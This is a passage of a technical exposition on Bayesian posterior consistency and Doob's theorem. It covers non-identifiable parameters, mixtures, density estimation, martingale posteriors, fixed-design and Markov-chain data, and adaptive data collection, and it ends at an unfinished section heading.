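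The posterior probability that $p$ is within 0.05 of 0.6 is about 0.999, but the probability that it is within 0.01 of 0.6 is only about 0.48. With 60,000 heads in 100,000 tosses, the standard deviation is about 0.0015, and the probability that $p$ is within 0.01 of 0.6 differs from 1 by less than one in a billion. Doob's theorem applies to every fixed neighbourhood, but the posterior takes more tosses to concentrate in a smaller one.

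A direct check of consistency is short here. The posterior mean is $m = (h+1)/(n+2)$, which tends to the true heads probability. The posterior variance is

$$\frac{m(1-m)}{n+3} \le \frac{1}{4(n+3)},$$

which tends to zero whatever the tosses show. By Chebyshev's inequality, the posterior is consistent at every value of $p$, including 0 and 1.

### When the data reveal only a sum

Suppose that the observations have a normal distribution with mean $a + b$ and variance 1, written $N(a+b, 1)$, and that $a$ and $b$ have independent $N(0,1)$ priors. The pair $(a, b)$ is not identifiable because, for example, $(3, -2)$ and $(-1, 2)$ both produce data with distribution $N(1, 1)$.

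The sum $s = a + b$ has prior $N(0, 2)$. After $n$ observations with average $\bar{x}$, its posterior is normal with mean $n\bar{x}/(n + \tfrac12)$ and variance $1/(n + \tfrac12)$, so it concentrates on the true sum. Given $s$, the distribution of $a$ is $N(s/2, 1/2)$. No observation changes this conditional distribution, because the data depend on $a$ and $b$ only through $s$. The posterior variance of $a$ is therefore

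$$\frac12 + \frac{1}{4n+2},$$

which starts at 1 and never falls below 1/2.

If the true sum is 1, the posterior probability that $a$ is positive tends to

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1/2}{\sqrt{1/2}}\right) = \Phi(0.707) \approx 0.76,$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. When the observations average exactly 1, it is 0.745 after ten of them and 0.759 after a hundred. It tends to the same limit whether the true pair is $(3, -2)$, where $a$ is positive, or $(-1, 2)$, where $a$ is negative.

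For a general sum $s$, the statistician's posterior probability that $a$ is positive converges to $\Phi(s/\sqrt2)$. Under the prior, $s/\sqrt2$ has a standard normal distribution, so this limit is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The expected posterior variance of the indicator of the event "$a$ is positive" therefore falls from 1/4 to only 1/6 in the limit.

The prior also continues to affect conclusions about $a$, however much data is collected. A colleague who gives $b$ a standard deviation of 3, but otherwise shares the statistician's assumptions, ends with a probability of about 0.54 that $a$ is positive. As they share more data, the two will come to agree about the sum to any accuracy, but they will still disagree about the probability that $a$ is positive.

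One can still learn the *identified function*, the part of the parameter that the distribution of the data determines. Kleijn states Doob's theorem with the distribution as the parameter, which removes the need for a separate identifiability condition. In this form, the posterior concentrates on the true distribution, for almost every distribution under the prior. Anything that depends on $\theta$ only through $P_\theta$, such as $s$ in the example, is therefore known in the limit. Among the parameter values that share the true distribution, the limiting posterior is the prior conditional on that distribution.

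Economists call this collection of values the identified set. In the example, it is the line $a + b = 1$. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) gives conditions under which a posterior for the identified set concentrates around the true set. Two of them are that the posterior for the distribution of the data concentrates and that parameter values outside the set fit the data noticeably worse. A statistician who reports the set avoids presenting 0.76 as something she learned about $a$ from the data.

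### Mixture components without names

Mixture models have the same problem in a milder form. Suppose 30% of a population has distribution $N(0,1)$ and 70% has distribution $N(3,1)$, and a statistician wants to learn the two weights and means. The distribution of the data is the same whichever group is called "component 1". If her prior is symmetric in the two labels, so is every posterior, and the probability that component 1 has the smaller mean stays at 1/2. Her posterior mean for the centre of component 1 tends to 1.5, which is not the centre of either group. Statisticians call this problem *label switching*.

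Considering only properties that do not depend on the labels avoids this problem. Miller (2022), in *Consistency of mixture models with a prior on the number of components*, also allows the number of components to be unknown. Miller sorts the components by their parameters, so that each mixture has only one description, and applies Doob's theorem to the sorted model. To return to the original parameters, he replaces a neighbourhood of the true value with the union of its relabelled copies. The posterior probability of this union tends to 1, as does that of the true number of components. Agostino Nobile used Doob's theorem in this way in 1994, but required continuity conditions that Miller does not.

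Sorting works only if the components differ. A mixture of 30% $N(0,1)$ and 70% $N(0,1)$ is $N(0,1)$, so the data cannot determine the weights or the number of components. Miller assumes that equal components have prior probability zero, so they can be excluded from the proof. The proof also requires that the distribution of the data determine the weights and their component parameters, apart from order. This holds for mixtures of normal, Poisson and many other distributions.

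The theorem concerns a prior that gives positive probability to finite numbers of components. Miller and Matthew Harrison showed in 2013 and 2014 that Dirichlet process mixtures, a popular alternative, are inconsistent for the number of components, even when the component distributions have the right form. This does not contradict Doob's theorem, because a Dirichlet process mixture has infinitely many components with prior probability 1, so every finite mixture lies in the exceptional set.

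The same device also works for models other than simple mixtures. In *A Bayesian Approach to Functional Regression*, Berrendero, Coín and Cuevas (2025) predict a number from a curve's height at a few unknown times, each with its own coefficient. Reordering the times together with their coefficients doesn't change the prediction, so they prove consistency up to reordering, including for the number of times. They must also rule out zero coefficients, because the data carry no information about a time whose coefficient is zero.

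Their prior therefore keeps every coefficient at least a small distance $\delta$ from zero. For Doob's theorem alone, it would be enough to give zero coefficients probability zero, since Miller's version allows any Borel subset as the parameter set. They also assume that the curve's heights at different times are never exact linear combinations of one another, because otherwise two different sets of times could give identical predictions.

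*On Bayesian Softmax-Gated Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) studies models that combine several regressions, called experts, using weights that depend on the input. Permuting the experts or splitting one into two identical experts leaves the distribution unchanged. The proof again restricts the parameters to a space where each distribution corresponds to only one parameter value, applies Doob's theorem there, and uses the result to prove consistency on the full space.

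### Densities as parameters

The unknown may be an entire probability density rather than a few numbers. Doob's original conditions did not cover this case, because a sequence of distributions with densities can converge to one without a density. For example, normal distributions with variances shrinking to zero can converge to a distribution concentrated at a single point. Lijoi and colleagues found a proof that does not require recovering the parameter first.

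Their proof follows the square root of the posterior probability. For a set $A$ of densities, write $\Pi_n(A)$ for its posterior probability after $n$ observations. Let $f_{n,A}$ be the predictive density for the next observation using only the densities in $A$, and $f_n$ the predictive density using all of them. Then

$$E\big[\sqrt{\Pi_{n+1}(A)} \,\big|\, F_n\big] = \sqrt{\Pi_n(A)}\,\big(1 - h(f_{n,A}, f_n)\big),$$

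where $h(f, g) = 1 - \int \sqrt{fg}$ measures how far apart two densities are. It is half the square of the *Hellinger distance*, which is the square root of $\int(\sqrt f - \sqrt g)^2$.

Each observation thus lowers the expected value of $\sqrt{\Pi_n(A)}$ by the expected value of $\sqrt{\Pi_n(A)}\,h(f_{n,A}, f_n)$. Since the square root starts at 1 or less and cannot be negative, these expected decreases add up to at most 1, so $\sqrt{\Pi_n(A)}\,h(f_{n,A}, f_n)$ tends to zero almost surely. If $A$ keeps a positive posterior probability in the limit, its predictions must therefore come to agree with those of the whole posterior.

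Suppose posterior probability remained in every small ball around each of two different densities. The predictions from each ball would then have to approach the overall prediction. But predictions from a small ball stay close to its centre, so predictions from the two balls cannot approach the same limit. Only one density can remain, and the last step of the proof shows that it generated the data.

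The modern statement of the theorem covers this case without separate treatment. The densities on the real line form a complete separable space under the Hellinger distance, and Kleijn obtains consistency for them as a corollary of Doob's theorem. Unlike the proof by recovery, the square-root argument still explains why rival densities lose their probability.

Lijoi and colleagues also argue that if the prior gives positive probability to every Hellinger neighbourhood, the posterior can fail only at isolated densities. This does not follow, because full support implies only that the set of densities where the posterior fails contains no whole neighbourhood. For example, a uniform prior on a coin's heads probability gives positive probability to every interval but zero probability to the set of rational numbers, none of which is isolated.

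### Distributions that almost coincide

In an identifiable model, no two parameter values have exactly the same distribution, but parameter values far from the true one can still have distributions arbitrarily close to the true distribution. Bariletto, Flores and Walker (2025), in *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability*, study models in which this cannot happen.

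They call a model *sequentially identifiable* at $\theta_\star$ if $\theta_j \to \theta_\star$ for every sequence $\theta_1, \theta_2, \dots$ whose distributions converge weakly to that of $\theta_\star$. For real-valued data with a density, weak convergence means that the distribution functions converge at every point. By their theorem, the posterior is consistent at $\theta_\star$ if the model is sequentially identifiable there and the prior gives positive probability to every Kullback–Leibler neighbourhood of $\theta_\star$. Such a neighbourhood contains the parameter values whose expected log-likelihood per observation, under $\theta_\star$, is less than some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ below that of $\theta_\star$.

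The proof starts from a theorem of Lorraine Schwartz that, under the Kullback–Leibler condition, the posterior concentrates on distributions weakly close to the true one. Sequential identifiability then ensures that these distributions all have parameters near $\theta_\star$. Doob's theorem assumes less and gives consistency at almost every parameter value, but with the newer result one can check a particular value.

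The paper illustrates the difference with densities on the interval from 0 to 1,

$$f_\theta(x) = \frac{1 + \cos(\theta x)}{1 + \sin(\theta)/\theta}, \qquad \theta \ge 0,$$

where $f_0$ is the uniform density. As $\theta$ grows, the density oscillates faster and faster between 0 and about 2. The oscillations average out, so the distribution function approaches that of the uniform distribution, although the density does not. The model is identifiable everywhere and sequentially identifiable at every $\theta > 0$, but not at 0.

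The maximum likelihood estimate diverges to infinity here, whatever the true value of $\theta$. For any finite data set, some large $\theta$ puts a peak of the cosine close to every observation, which makes the likelihood about $2^n$. Within any bounded range of $\theta$, the likelihood stays below this once $n$ is large. The posterior does better because it averages over $\theta$. If the prior has full support, the posterior is consistent at every $\theta > 0$. Bariletto and colleagues also prove consistency at $\theta = 0$, provided that the prior density falls off at least as fast as $\theta^{-(1+\alpha)}$ for some $\alpha > 0$, as an exponential density does.

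Bariletto and colleagues conclude that parametric models can be regarded as universally consistent, apart from highly artificial constructions. Their examples support this for everyday models, such as exponential families and normal mixtures with a fixed number of components. But the conclusion assumes that nearby densities have nearby parameters, which is false for the pair $(a, b)$ and for unsorted mixtures.

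Inconsistency can arise more easily when a model has infinitely many dimensions. In Andrew Barron's 1988 counterexample, the prior puts some probability on densities that jump between 0 and 2 on ever finer intervals. When the data are uniform, the posterior probability of these densities comes arbitrarily close to 1 infinitely often. Bariletto and Walker (2025), in *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency*, show that the posterior is consistent at every density in the model except the uniform. For the densities that jump between 0 and 2, this follows directly from Doob's theorem, since each has positive prior probability.

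### Uncertainty about data not yet seen

Doob's theorem can also be used to compute a posterior. If an infinite record would reveal the parameter, a statistician's uncertainty about the parameter is the same as her uncertainty about the rest of the record. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021) build a method of inference on this idea in *Martingale posterior distributions*.

The coin in the earlier example landed heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. The statistician simulates toss 1,001, giving heads probability 601/1,002, her current posterior mean. She updates the posterior as if the simulated toss were real, simulates the next toss using the new posterior mean, and continues. The fraction of heads in the extended record converges to a limit, perhaps 0.59. If she starts again from the original 1,000 tosses, the limit may be 0.62. Over many repetitions, the limits follow the Beta(601, 401) distribution,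 her posterior after the original tosses.

Simulating from the predictive distribution is equivalent to drawing $p$ from the current posterior and then tossing a coin with that heads probability. By Doob's theorem, the completed record determines the $p$ that generated it. Fong and colleagues call this procedure *predictive resampling*.

They demonstrate it on a normal distribution with unknown mean, an $N(0,1)$ prior and ten observations, for which the posterior mean is 1.84 and the posterior variance is 1/11. They extend the data with 1,000 simulated observations many times and record the final posterior mean each time. The variance of these means is $1/11 - 1/1011$, so their standard deviation is 0.300, compared with 0.302 for the exact posterior. It is slightly smaller because some uncertainty would remain after 1,010 observations.

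Fong and colleagues then drop the prior and the likelihood. The statistician instead specifies directly how to predict the next observation from the previous ones, and the distribution of the limiting estimate is called the *martingale posterior*. The predictions have to satisfy a martingale condition so that a limit exists. The prediction method need not come from a prior, but Doob's theorem no longer guarantees that the limit is a parameter that generated the data.

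When the parameter is not identifiable, predictive resampling can fail even with ordinary Bayesian predictions. In the example with $a + b$, an infinite record determines only $s$, so the posterior mean of $a$ tends to $s/2$. After ten real observations, the values of $s/2$ across simulated records have a standard deviation of 0.15, whereas the posterior standard deviation of $a$ is 0.72. Treating these values as draws from the posterior of $a$ would therefore greatly understate the uncertainty about $a$.

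In *On the design distribution for predictive Bayesian regression*, Sun and Fong (2026) found this failure in a regression with 100 observations and 400 coefficients. Predictive resampling in a regression requires new inputs as well as new responses, and the inputs are usually drawn from those already observed. But 100 input vectors span at most 100 of the 400 dimensions. Changing the coefficients in the remaining directions does not change any prediction at these inputs, so the posterior mean stays fixed in those directions and the simulation shows no uncertainty there. As a result, the resampled distribution did not match the exact posterior.

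Drawing the inputs from a standard normal distribution restored the match, because such inputs vary in every direction. Drawing them from the distribution that generated the original inputs also worked. Sun and Fong use Doob's theorem to prove that any input distribution gives the ordinary posterior if it makes the coefficients identifiable.

Martingale posteriors that do not come from a prior generally lack this property. One published rule for single-coefficient regression updates the estimate by a small step after each simulated observation. Sun and Fong calculate that doubling the variance of the simulated inputs doubles the variance of the posterior, even though the real data and the predictions for any given input stay the same.

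## Fixed designs and dependent data: do the observations keep carrying information?

When observations are independent draws from one distribution, the hundredth is as informative as the first, and identifiability is enough for Doob's theorem. If the observations differ in distribution, later ones may carry less and less information, so that even infinitely many leave the parameter uncertain. If they depend on one another, later observations may only repeat earlier ones.

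### A regression whose information runs out

A statistician wants to learn a slope $b$ from observations

$$y_i = b x_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where the errors $\varepsilon_i$ are independent with distribution $N(0,1)$. She fixes the inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$ in advance (the next section covers inputs that depend on earlier results). Her prior for $b$ is $N(0,1)$. If no input is zero, $b$ is identifiable from every single observation, because $y_i$ has mean $b x_i$.

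Each observation adds $x_i^2$ to the precision of her posterior, which is the reciprocal of its variance. With $S_n = x_1^2 + \dots + x_n^2$, the posterior after $n$ observations is normal with

$$\text{mean } \frac{\sum_{i \le n} x_i y_i}{1 + S_n} \quad\text{and variance } \frac{1}{1+S_n}.$$

The variance therefore tends to zero exactly when the sum of the squared inputs diverges. Three designs show the range of behaviour:

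| Posterior variance of $b$ | $x_i = 1$ | $x_i = 1/\sqrt{i}$ | $x_i = 1/i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| after 10 observations | 0.091 | 0.255 | 0.392 |
| after 100 | 0.0099 | 0.162 | 0.380 |
| after 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.065 | 0.378 |
| limit | 0 | 0 | 0.378 |

With $x_i = 1/i$, the squared inputs sum to $\pi^2/6 \approx 1.645$, so the variance converges to $1/2.645 \approx 0.38$. The first observation alone reduces it to 0.5. With $x_i = 1/\sqrt{i}$, the sum diverges, but only logarithmically in $n$, so reducing the variance to 0.01 takes about $5.6 \times 10^{42}$ observations. With constant inputs of 1, it takes 99.

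If the sum diverges, the posterior is consistent at every $b$, not just at almost every $b$. The posterior variance is also the expected squared distance between the posterior mean and $b$. When it tends to zero, the infinite record determines $b$, and Lévy's law implies that the posterior mean converges to the true slope for almost every slope. The error of the posterior mean is

$$\frac{\sum_{i \le n} x_i \varepsilon_i - b}{1+S_n}.$$

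For given errors $\varepsilon_i$, changing $b$ shifts this by an amount that tends to zero. So if the posterior mean converges to the truth at one slope, it does so at every slope.

When the sum converges, no method of analysis can determine $b$ with certainty, even from infinitely many observations. Suppose the statistician knows that $b$ is either 0 or 1, with equal probabilities, and that $x_i = 1/i$. The best guess is wrong with probability 0.31 when it uses only the first observation, and still wrong with probability 0.26 when it uses all of them.

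The sum-of-squares condition is specific to normal errors. If the errors are instead uniform between $-1$ and $1$, observations at $x_i = 1/i$ do determine the slope. Each observation rules out every slope above $i(y_i + 1)$, which exceeds the true slope $b$ by $i(1+\varepsilon_i)$. For any small $\delta > 0$, this excess is below $\delta$ with probability $\delta/(2i)$. These probabilities sum to infinity and the errors are independent, so by the second Borel–Cantelli lemma the excess falls below $\delta$ infinitely often. The lower bounds get arbitrarily close to $b$ in the same way.

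### Disjoint sets of records

Choi and Ramamoorthi (2008), in *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions*, give a condition that replaces identifiability for any kind of data. Let $P_\theta^\infty$ be the distribution of the infinite record when the parameter is $\theta$. Under the usual assumptions about the spaces, the posterior is consistent at almost every $\theta$ under the prior if and only if, after removing a set of parameter values with prior probability zero, we can give each remaining $\theta$ a set $E_\theta$ of infinite records such that

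- $P_\theta^\infty(E_\theta) = 1$,
- $E_\theta$ and $E_{\theta'}$ have no record in common when $\theta \ne \theta'$, and
- the pairs $(\theta, y)$ with $y$ in $E_\theta$ form a measurable set.

One direction of the proof constructs the sets from the posterior. For almost every record, the posterior distributions converge to a limiting distribution. Let $E_\theta$ be the set of records for which this limit puts all its probability on $\theta$. The limit can put all its probability on at most one value, so the sets are disjoint. Consistency at $\theta$ means that $E_\theta$ has probability 1 under $P_\theta^\infty$.

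For the other direction, a record in $E_\theta$ belongs to no $E_{\theta'}$ with $\theta' \neq \theta$, so it determines $\theta$. The function from records to parameters is measurable for the same reason as in Miller's proof for independent draws. Lévy's law then gives convergence under the joint distribution, which implies consistency at almost every $\theta$ by Fubini's theorem.

The regression with $x_i = 1/i$ fails this test. Choi and Ramamoorthi use a theorem of Shepp to show that when the squared inputs have a finite sum and the errors are normal, the distributions of the infinite record under different slopes assign probability zero to the same events. A set of records with probability 1 under one slope therefore has probability 1 under every slope, and any two such sets overlap. So the posterior cannot be consistent at almost every slope unless the prior puts all its weight on one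 slope.

### Why separating each pair is not enough

If there are only countably many parameter values, we can check them two at a time. For each pair $\theta$ and $\theta'$, we look for an event with probability 1 under $\theta$ and probability 0 under $\theta'$. We then fix $\theta$ and intersect these events over the countably many other values $\theta'$ to get $E_\theta$. With uncountably many values, the intersection may have probability zero or fail to be measurable. Choi and Ramamoorthi warn that the step from pairs to the whole family "can be formidable".

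Sometimes the step is impossible. Suppose a machine prints the same number between 0 and 1 over and over. Either an engineer set it to print $u$, or the machine drew its number from the uniform distribution when someone switched it on. The parameter is $u$ in the first case and the label "random" in the second. An observer gives "random" probability 1/2 and spreads the other half uniformly over the possible values of $u$.

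Every pair of hypotheses is perfectly separated. For example, the event "the machine prints 0.37 forever" has probability 1 if the setting is 0.37, and probability 0 if the machine drew its number at random. Yet the observer's posterior for "random" stays at 1/2. The printed number has a uniform distribution whether the machine drew it or the engineer set it, so the first number is no evidence either way, and the later ones only repeat it.

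The disjoint sets don't exist here because the set for each setting $u$ must contain the record that repeats $u$. The set for "random" would therefore have to exclude almost all of these records, which would make its probability under "random" 0.

### Any consistent estimator will do

In practice, it is easier to find the sets using a *strongly consistent* estimator, which converges almost surely to the true parameter value, whatever that value is. If such an estimator exists, the posterior is consistent at almost every parameter value under the prior (Theorem 6.9 in Ghosal and van der Vaart's 2017 book). Moradipari, Pedramfar and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Bayesian Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling in Reinforcement Learning*, restate this theorem for general data and add that the posterior mean of every function with a finite prior mean converges to the function's true value.

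To prove this, let $T_n$ be the estimate from the first $n$ observations, and let $T$ be its limit, or some fixed value if there is no limit. $T$ is a limit of measurable functions, so it is a measurable function of the infinite record, and the proof does not need the Lusin–Souslin theorem. Under the joint distribution, $T = \theta$ almost surely. The infinite record therefore determines almost surely whether $\theta$ is in any measurable set $B$, and the posterior probability of $B$ converges almost surely to 1 if $\theta$ is in $B$ and to 0 otherwise. Applying this to countably many neighbourhoods, as for independent draws, completes the proof.

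The estimator need not be Bayesian, and nobody has to compute it. In the regression with normal errors, the least-squares estimate $\sum x_i y_i / S_n$ is strongly consistent when $S_n$ diverges. So for every prior, the posterior is consistent at almost every slope, even if the posterior has no simple formula.

It also suffices for $T_n$ to converge to $\theta$ only in probability, meaning that the chance of an error larger than any fixed size tends to zero. This chance still tends to zero when averaged over the prior, so some subsequence of the estimates converges almost surely under the joint distribution, and the same proof applies to that subsequence.

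In this last step, a Bayesian can choose one subsequence that works for almost every parameter value because she first averages over the values using the prior. But Simons (1971) points out in *Identifying Probability Limits* that the right subsequence may depend on the unknown parameter. He shows that one cannot always convert estimates that converge in probability into estimates that converge almost surely at every parameter value.

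Conversely, a consistent posterior yields a consistent estimator. Szabó and van der Vaart (2023), in *Bayesian Statistics*, estimate the parameter by the centre of the smallest, or nearly smallest, ball that contains at least half the posterior probability. If the posterior is consistent, a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the truth eventually has posterior probability close to 1. The estimator's ball then has radius at most slightly larger than $\varepsilon$, and it must overlap the ball around the truth, since otherwise their probabilities would add up to more than 1. Its centre is therefore within about $2\varepsilon$ of the truth.

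Shalizi asks in *Frequentist Consistency of Bayesian Procedures* whether Bayesian methods are ever consistent when no other method is. They are not, because anyone can use the centre of the ball as an ordinary estimate. For discrete problems, *A taxonomy of estimator consistency on discrete estimation problems* (2019) proves that if the posterior is inconsistent, no estimator is consistent.

### Separation without a prior

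Leo Breiman, Lucien Le Cam and Lorraine Schwartz studied the same problem in 1964 without a prior. According to Simons, they found necessary and sufficient conditions for a function $\phi(\theta)$ of the parameter to have an exact estimator, meaning a measurable function of the data that equals $\phi(\theta)$ with probability 1 under every $\theta$. For an infinite record, having an exact estimator means that the complete data would reveal $\phi(\theta)$.

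They use *zero–one sets*, which are events whose probability is either 0 or 1 under each parameter value. The connection to exact estimators is easy to see when $\phi(\theta)$ is a real number. If an exact estimator exists, then for each rational number $q$ the event "the estimate is at most $q$" has probability 1 when $\phi(\theta) \le q$ and probability 0 otherwise. Conversely, given such an event for every rational $q$, one can estimate $\phi(\theta)$ by the greatest lower bound of the numbers $q$ whose events occur. Because there are only countably many events, this estimate is correct with probability 1 under each $\theta$.

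The two failures above differ in their zero–one sets. In the regression with $x_i = 1/i$, a zero–one set must have the same probability under every slope, so we cannot recover any non-constant function of $b$ exactly from the record. The printing machine has many zero–one sets, such as "the machine prints 0.37 forever", but none has probability 1 under "random" and probability 0 under every setting.

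The prior-free requirement is stricter than Doob's because it allows no exceptional set. If the observer gave "random" probability zero, her posterior would be consistent at every setting $u$, and she could ignore the exception at "random". There would still be no exact estimator of the parameter.

### Regression with unknown noise

The disjoint-set criterion is most useful when the posterior is too complicated to calculate. Choi and Ramamoorthi apply it to the regression

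$$y_i = \alpha + \beta x_i + \varepsilon_i$$

with fixed inputs, where the intercept, the slope and the whole density $f$ of the errors are unknown. They assume that $f$ is symmetric around 0, and continuous and positive at 0. The inputs must satisfy one condition. For some $c > 0$, infinitely many inputs are above $c$ and infinitely many are below $-c$. Then, for any prior on $(\alpha, \beta, f)$, the posterior is consistent at almost every triple.

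The sets are defined using the residuals $y_i - \alpha - \beta x_i$, which equal the errors if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are correct. A record belongs to the set for $(\alpha, \beta, f)$ if, for every number $t$, the fraction of residuals above $t$ converges to the probability that $f$ gives to values above $t$. The same convergence must also hold separately for the observations with inputs above $c$ and for those with inputs below $-c$. By the law of large numbers, each set has probability 1 under its own triple.

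Suppose one record belonged to the sets of two different triples. If the two lines were the same, the residuals would be too, and their frequencies would determine $f$, so the triples would be identical. The lines must therefore differ, and in at least one of the two groups of observations, one line lies above the other by at least some fixed $\eta > 0$. In that group, half the points lie above the upper line in the long run, because its errors are symmetric, and all of these points are more than $\eta$ above the lower line. But the lower line's errors are also symmetric and have positive density near 0, so in the long run fewer than half of them exceed $\eta$. This is a contradiction, so the sets are disjoint.

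The condition on the inputs is stronger than the divergence of $S_n$. The design $x_i = 1/\sqrt{i}$ violates it because its inputs are all positive and shrink to zero. Some stronger condition is necessary when the intercept is unknown, because if every input is 1, $S_n$ diverges but the data depend on $\alpha$ and $\beta$ only through their sum. For random inputs, Yatracos (2006), in *On consistent statistical procedures in regression*, gives necessary and sufficient conditions for consistent procedures to exist.

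None of these results gives a rate. Ghosal and van der Vaart obtain rates at a given parameter value in *Convergence rates of posterior distributions for noniid observations* (2007). For independent observations, they measure the distance between two parameter values by averaging the squared Hellinger distances over the observations. A user has to check whether a small average distance implies that the parameter values are close. In the normal regression, the average for slopes $b$ and $b'$ is at most $(b-b')^2 S_n/(4n)$. When $x_i = 1/i$, this bound tends to zero for every pair of slopes, so the posterior concentrates in the averaged distance even though the posterior variance of $b$ stays at 0.38.

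### Stationary sequences and Markov chains

For dependent data, ergodicity can often take the place of the law of large numbers. A sequence is *stationary* if every block of consecutive observations has the same distribution wherever the block starts. A stationary sequence is *ergodic* if the long-run frequency of every pattern in such blocks almost surely equals the pattern's probability. Countably many patterns determine the distribution of the whole sequence, so two different stationary ergodic distributions give probability 1 to disjoint sets of records. The proof for independent draws then works with blocks in place of single observations. According to *Frequentist Consistency of Bayesian Procedures*, Lijoi, Prünster and Walker published a Doob-type result for stationary models in 2007.

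The printing machine shows why stationarity alone is not enough. Under "random", its output is stationary but not ergodic, because the long-run frequencies depend on the number the machine drew.

In a Markov chain, the distribution of the next state depends only on the present state. Consider a lamp that is on or off and switches with probability $s$ each minute, where $0 < s < 1$. The long-run frequencies of "on" and "off" are both $1/2$ whatever $s$ is, so they carry no information about $s$. But the frequency of the pair "on, then off" converges to $s/2$, which determines $s$.

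Nurieva and Veretennikov (2022), in *On consistency of Bayesian parameter estimations for a class of ergodic Markov models*, extend Doob's proof to chains with finitely or countably many states. They assume that different parameter values give different transition probabilities and that the distribution of the state converges to the same limit from any starting point. The frequency of the pair $(i, j)$ then converges to $\mu_i p_{ij}$, where $\mu_i$ is the long-run frequency of state $i$ and $p_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from $i$ to $j$. If the prior mean is finite, the posterior mean converges to the parameter almost surely under the joint distribution. Unlike some earlier results, theirs allows a finite record to be possible under one parameter value and impossible under another.

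Their theorem needs one more condition, which they do not state. The pair frequencies determine $p_{ij}$ only if $\mu_i$ is positive, so the transition probabilities that distinguish the parameter values must belong to states that the chain keeps visiting. Suppose a chain starts in state 0, moves to state 1 with probability $\theta$ and to state 2 otherwise, and after that moves to state 1 or state 2 with probability 1/2 each. Different values of $\theta$ give different transition probabilities, and the chain has the same limiting distribution from any starting point. But only the first move carries information about $\theta$. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean is 2/3 or 1/3 after that move and never changes.

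Other results for Markov data prove consistency at the particular parameter value that generated the data. *Stochastic Optimal Control with Side Information and Bayesian Learning* (2026) does this for observations whose distribution depends on an ergodic Markov chain, by showing that the average log-likelihood converges uniformly over the parameter values.

Often the statistician sees only noisy readings of the chain's state. For such models, *Posterior consistency for partially observed Markov models* (2016) uses two conditions. The first is that only parameter values near the truth have a high likelihood in the long run. The second is that the prior does not concentrate around values whose likelihood is too low. For identifiable ergodic models, the first condition follows from known results on the consistency of maximum likelihood. If the maximum likelihood estimate is consistent, the estimator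 criterion gives posterior consistency at almost every parameter value without the second condition. The second condition is needed to guarantee consistency at a particular value.

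## Adaptive data collection: when past results decide what is observed next

In the regressions above, the statistician fixed every input before the first observation. In many studies, however, the choice of what to observe next depends on earlier results. A clinical trial may assign more patients to the treatment that is doing better, and a computerised test may follow a correct answer with a harder question.

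At step $n$ the statistician takes an action $a_n$, such as giving a treatment or asking a question. She then sees an outcome $y_n$, whose distribution $p_\theta(y \mid a_n)$ depends on the action and the parameter $\theta$. Her record after $n$ steps is $H_n = (a_1, y_1, \dots, a_n, y_n)$, and $F_n$ is the information in it. A *policy* is a rule for choosing the next action based on the record, possibly with independent randomisation. Under the policy, she takes action $a$ at step $n$ with probability $q(a \mid H_{n-1})$.

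### Why the policy drops out of the posterior

Under the parameter value $\theta$, the record $H_n$ has probability (or density)

$$\prod_{i=1}^n q(a_i \mid H_{i-1})\; p_\theta(y_i \mid a_i).$$

The factors $q(a_i \mid H_{i-1})$ do not involve $\theta$. In Bayes' formula they come out of the integrals in the numerator and the denominator and cancel, so the posterior probability of a set $B$ of parameter values is

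$$\Pi(B \mid H_n) = \frac{\int_B \prod_{i} p_\theta(y_i \mid a_i)\,\Pi(d\theta)}{\int_\Theta \prod_{i} p_\theta(y_i \mid a_i)\,\Pi(d\theta)}.$$

The posterior is the same as if the statistician had fixed these actions in advance. She does not need to know the policy, provided that it used only the record and independent random numbers. *Bernstein-von Mises for Adaptively Collected Data* (Du, Nair and Janson, 2025) allows any such policy and absorbs its terms into the normalising constant.

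*Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation* (Kristensen and Parner, 2025) gives an example in which two investigators measure a treatment effect, with normal errors of standard deviation 2. Investigator A always takes ten measurements. Investigator B stops after five if their average exceeds 1. Both get the same data. The first five measurements average 0.77, so B continues, and all ten average 0.88. If both start from a normal prior with mean 1 and variance 4, both end with a posterior mean of 0.89, so B's option to stop early makes no difference to the result.

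### When the choice is itself evidence

The cancellation requires the next action to be independent of the parameter, given the record. This fails if whoever chooses the actions knows something about the parameter that is not in the record. For example, if an assistant knows the bias of a coin and requests more tosses only when the bias is 0.7, the request alone reveals the bias.

Kristensen and Parner show how large the effect can be by changing B's threshold in their trial. Instead of always being 1, the threshold equals the true effect minus 0.5, plus a normal error with standard deviation 0.1. B's analysis uses this relation but not the threshold's actual value. The decision to continue shows that the threshold was at least 0.77, so the true effect is probably above 1.2. B's posterior mean rises from 0.89 to 1.62, while A's stays at 0.89 because A would have continued in any case.

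Kristensen and Parner conclude that the prior for an adaptive trial should account for how the design parameters relate to the effect. This advice is sound when the designer had evidence that the analyst lacks. But a threshold can follow the true effect this closely only if the designer already knows the effect to within about 0.1. If the designer knew no more than what is in the analyst's prior, the threshold adds no information about the effect and the correction disappears.

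Selecting records after the fact also breaks the cancellation. Kristensen and Parner imagine an investigator who completes a study, finds the point at which the running success rate was highest, and discards everything after it. Suppose she tosses a coin twice, its heads probability is either 0.5 or 0.7 with equal prior probability, and she cuts at the earliest peak if there is a tie. She reports a single tail. If the second toss had been a head, the running rate would have risen from 0 to 0.5 and she would have reported both tosses, so both must have been tails. The correct posterior probability that the coin's heads probability is 0.7 is therefore $0.09/(0.09 + 0.25)$, or about 0.26. A reader who assumes she tossed the coin only once gets $0.3/(0.3+0.5) = 0.375$.

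### What the policy does change

The earlier convergence proof used only the fact that $F_{n+1}$ contains $F_n$, which is true of any growing record, so it holds for every policy. Under the joint distribution of the parameter, actions and outcomes, the posterior is still a martingale, and it still converges to the truth exactly when the infinite record determines the truth.

However, $F_\infty$ now depends on the policy. Two statisticians with the same prior and the same finite record have the same posterior, but if they follow different policies from then on, one may learn the truth while the other never does. We therefore have to ask whether the record produced by this particular policy determines the answer. Estimating the remaining variance by simulation requires simulating the policy as well as the outcomes.

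### The abandoned arm

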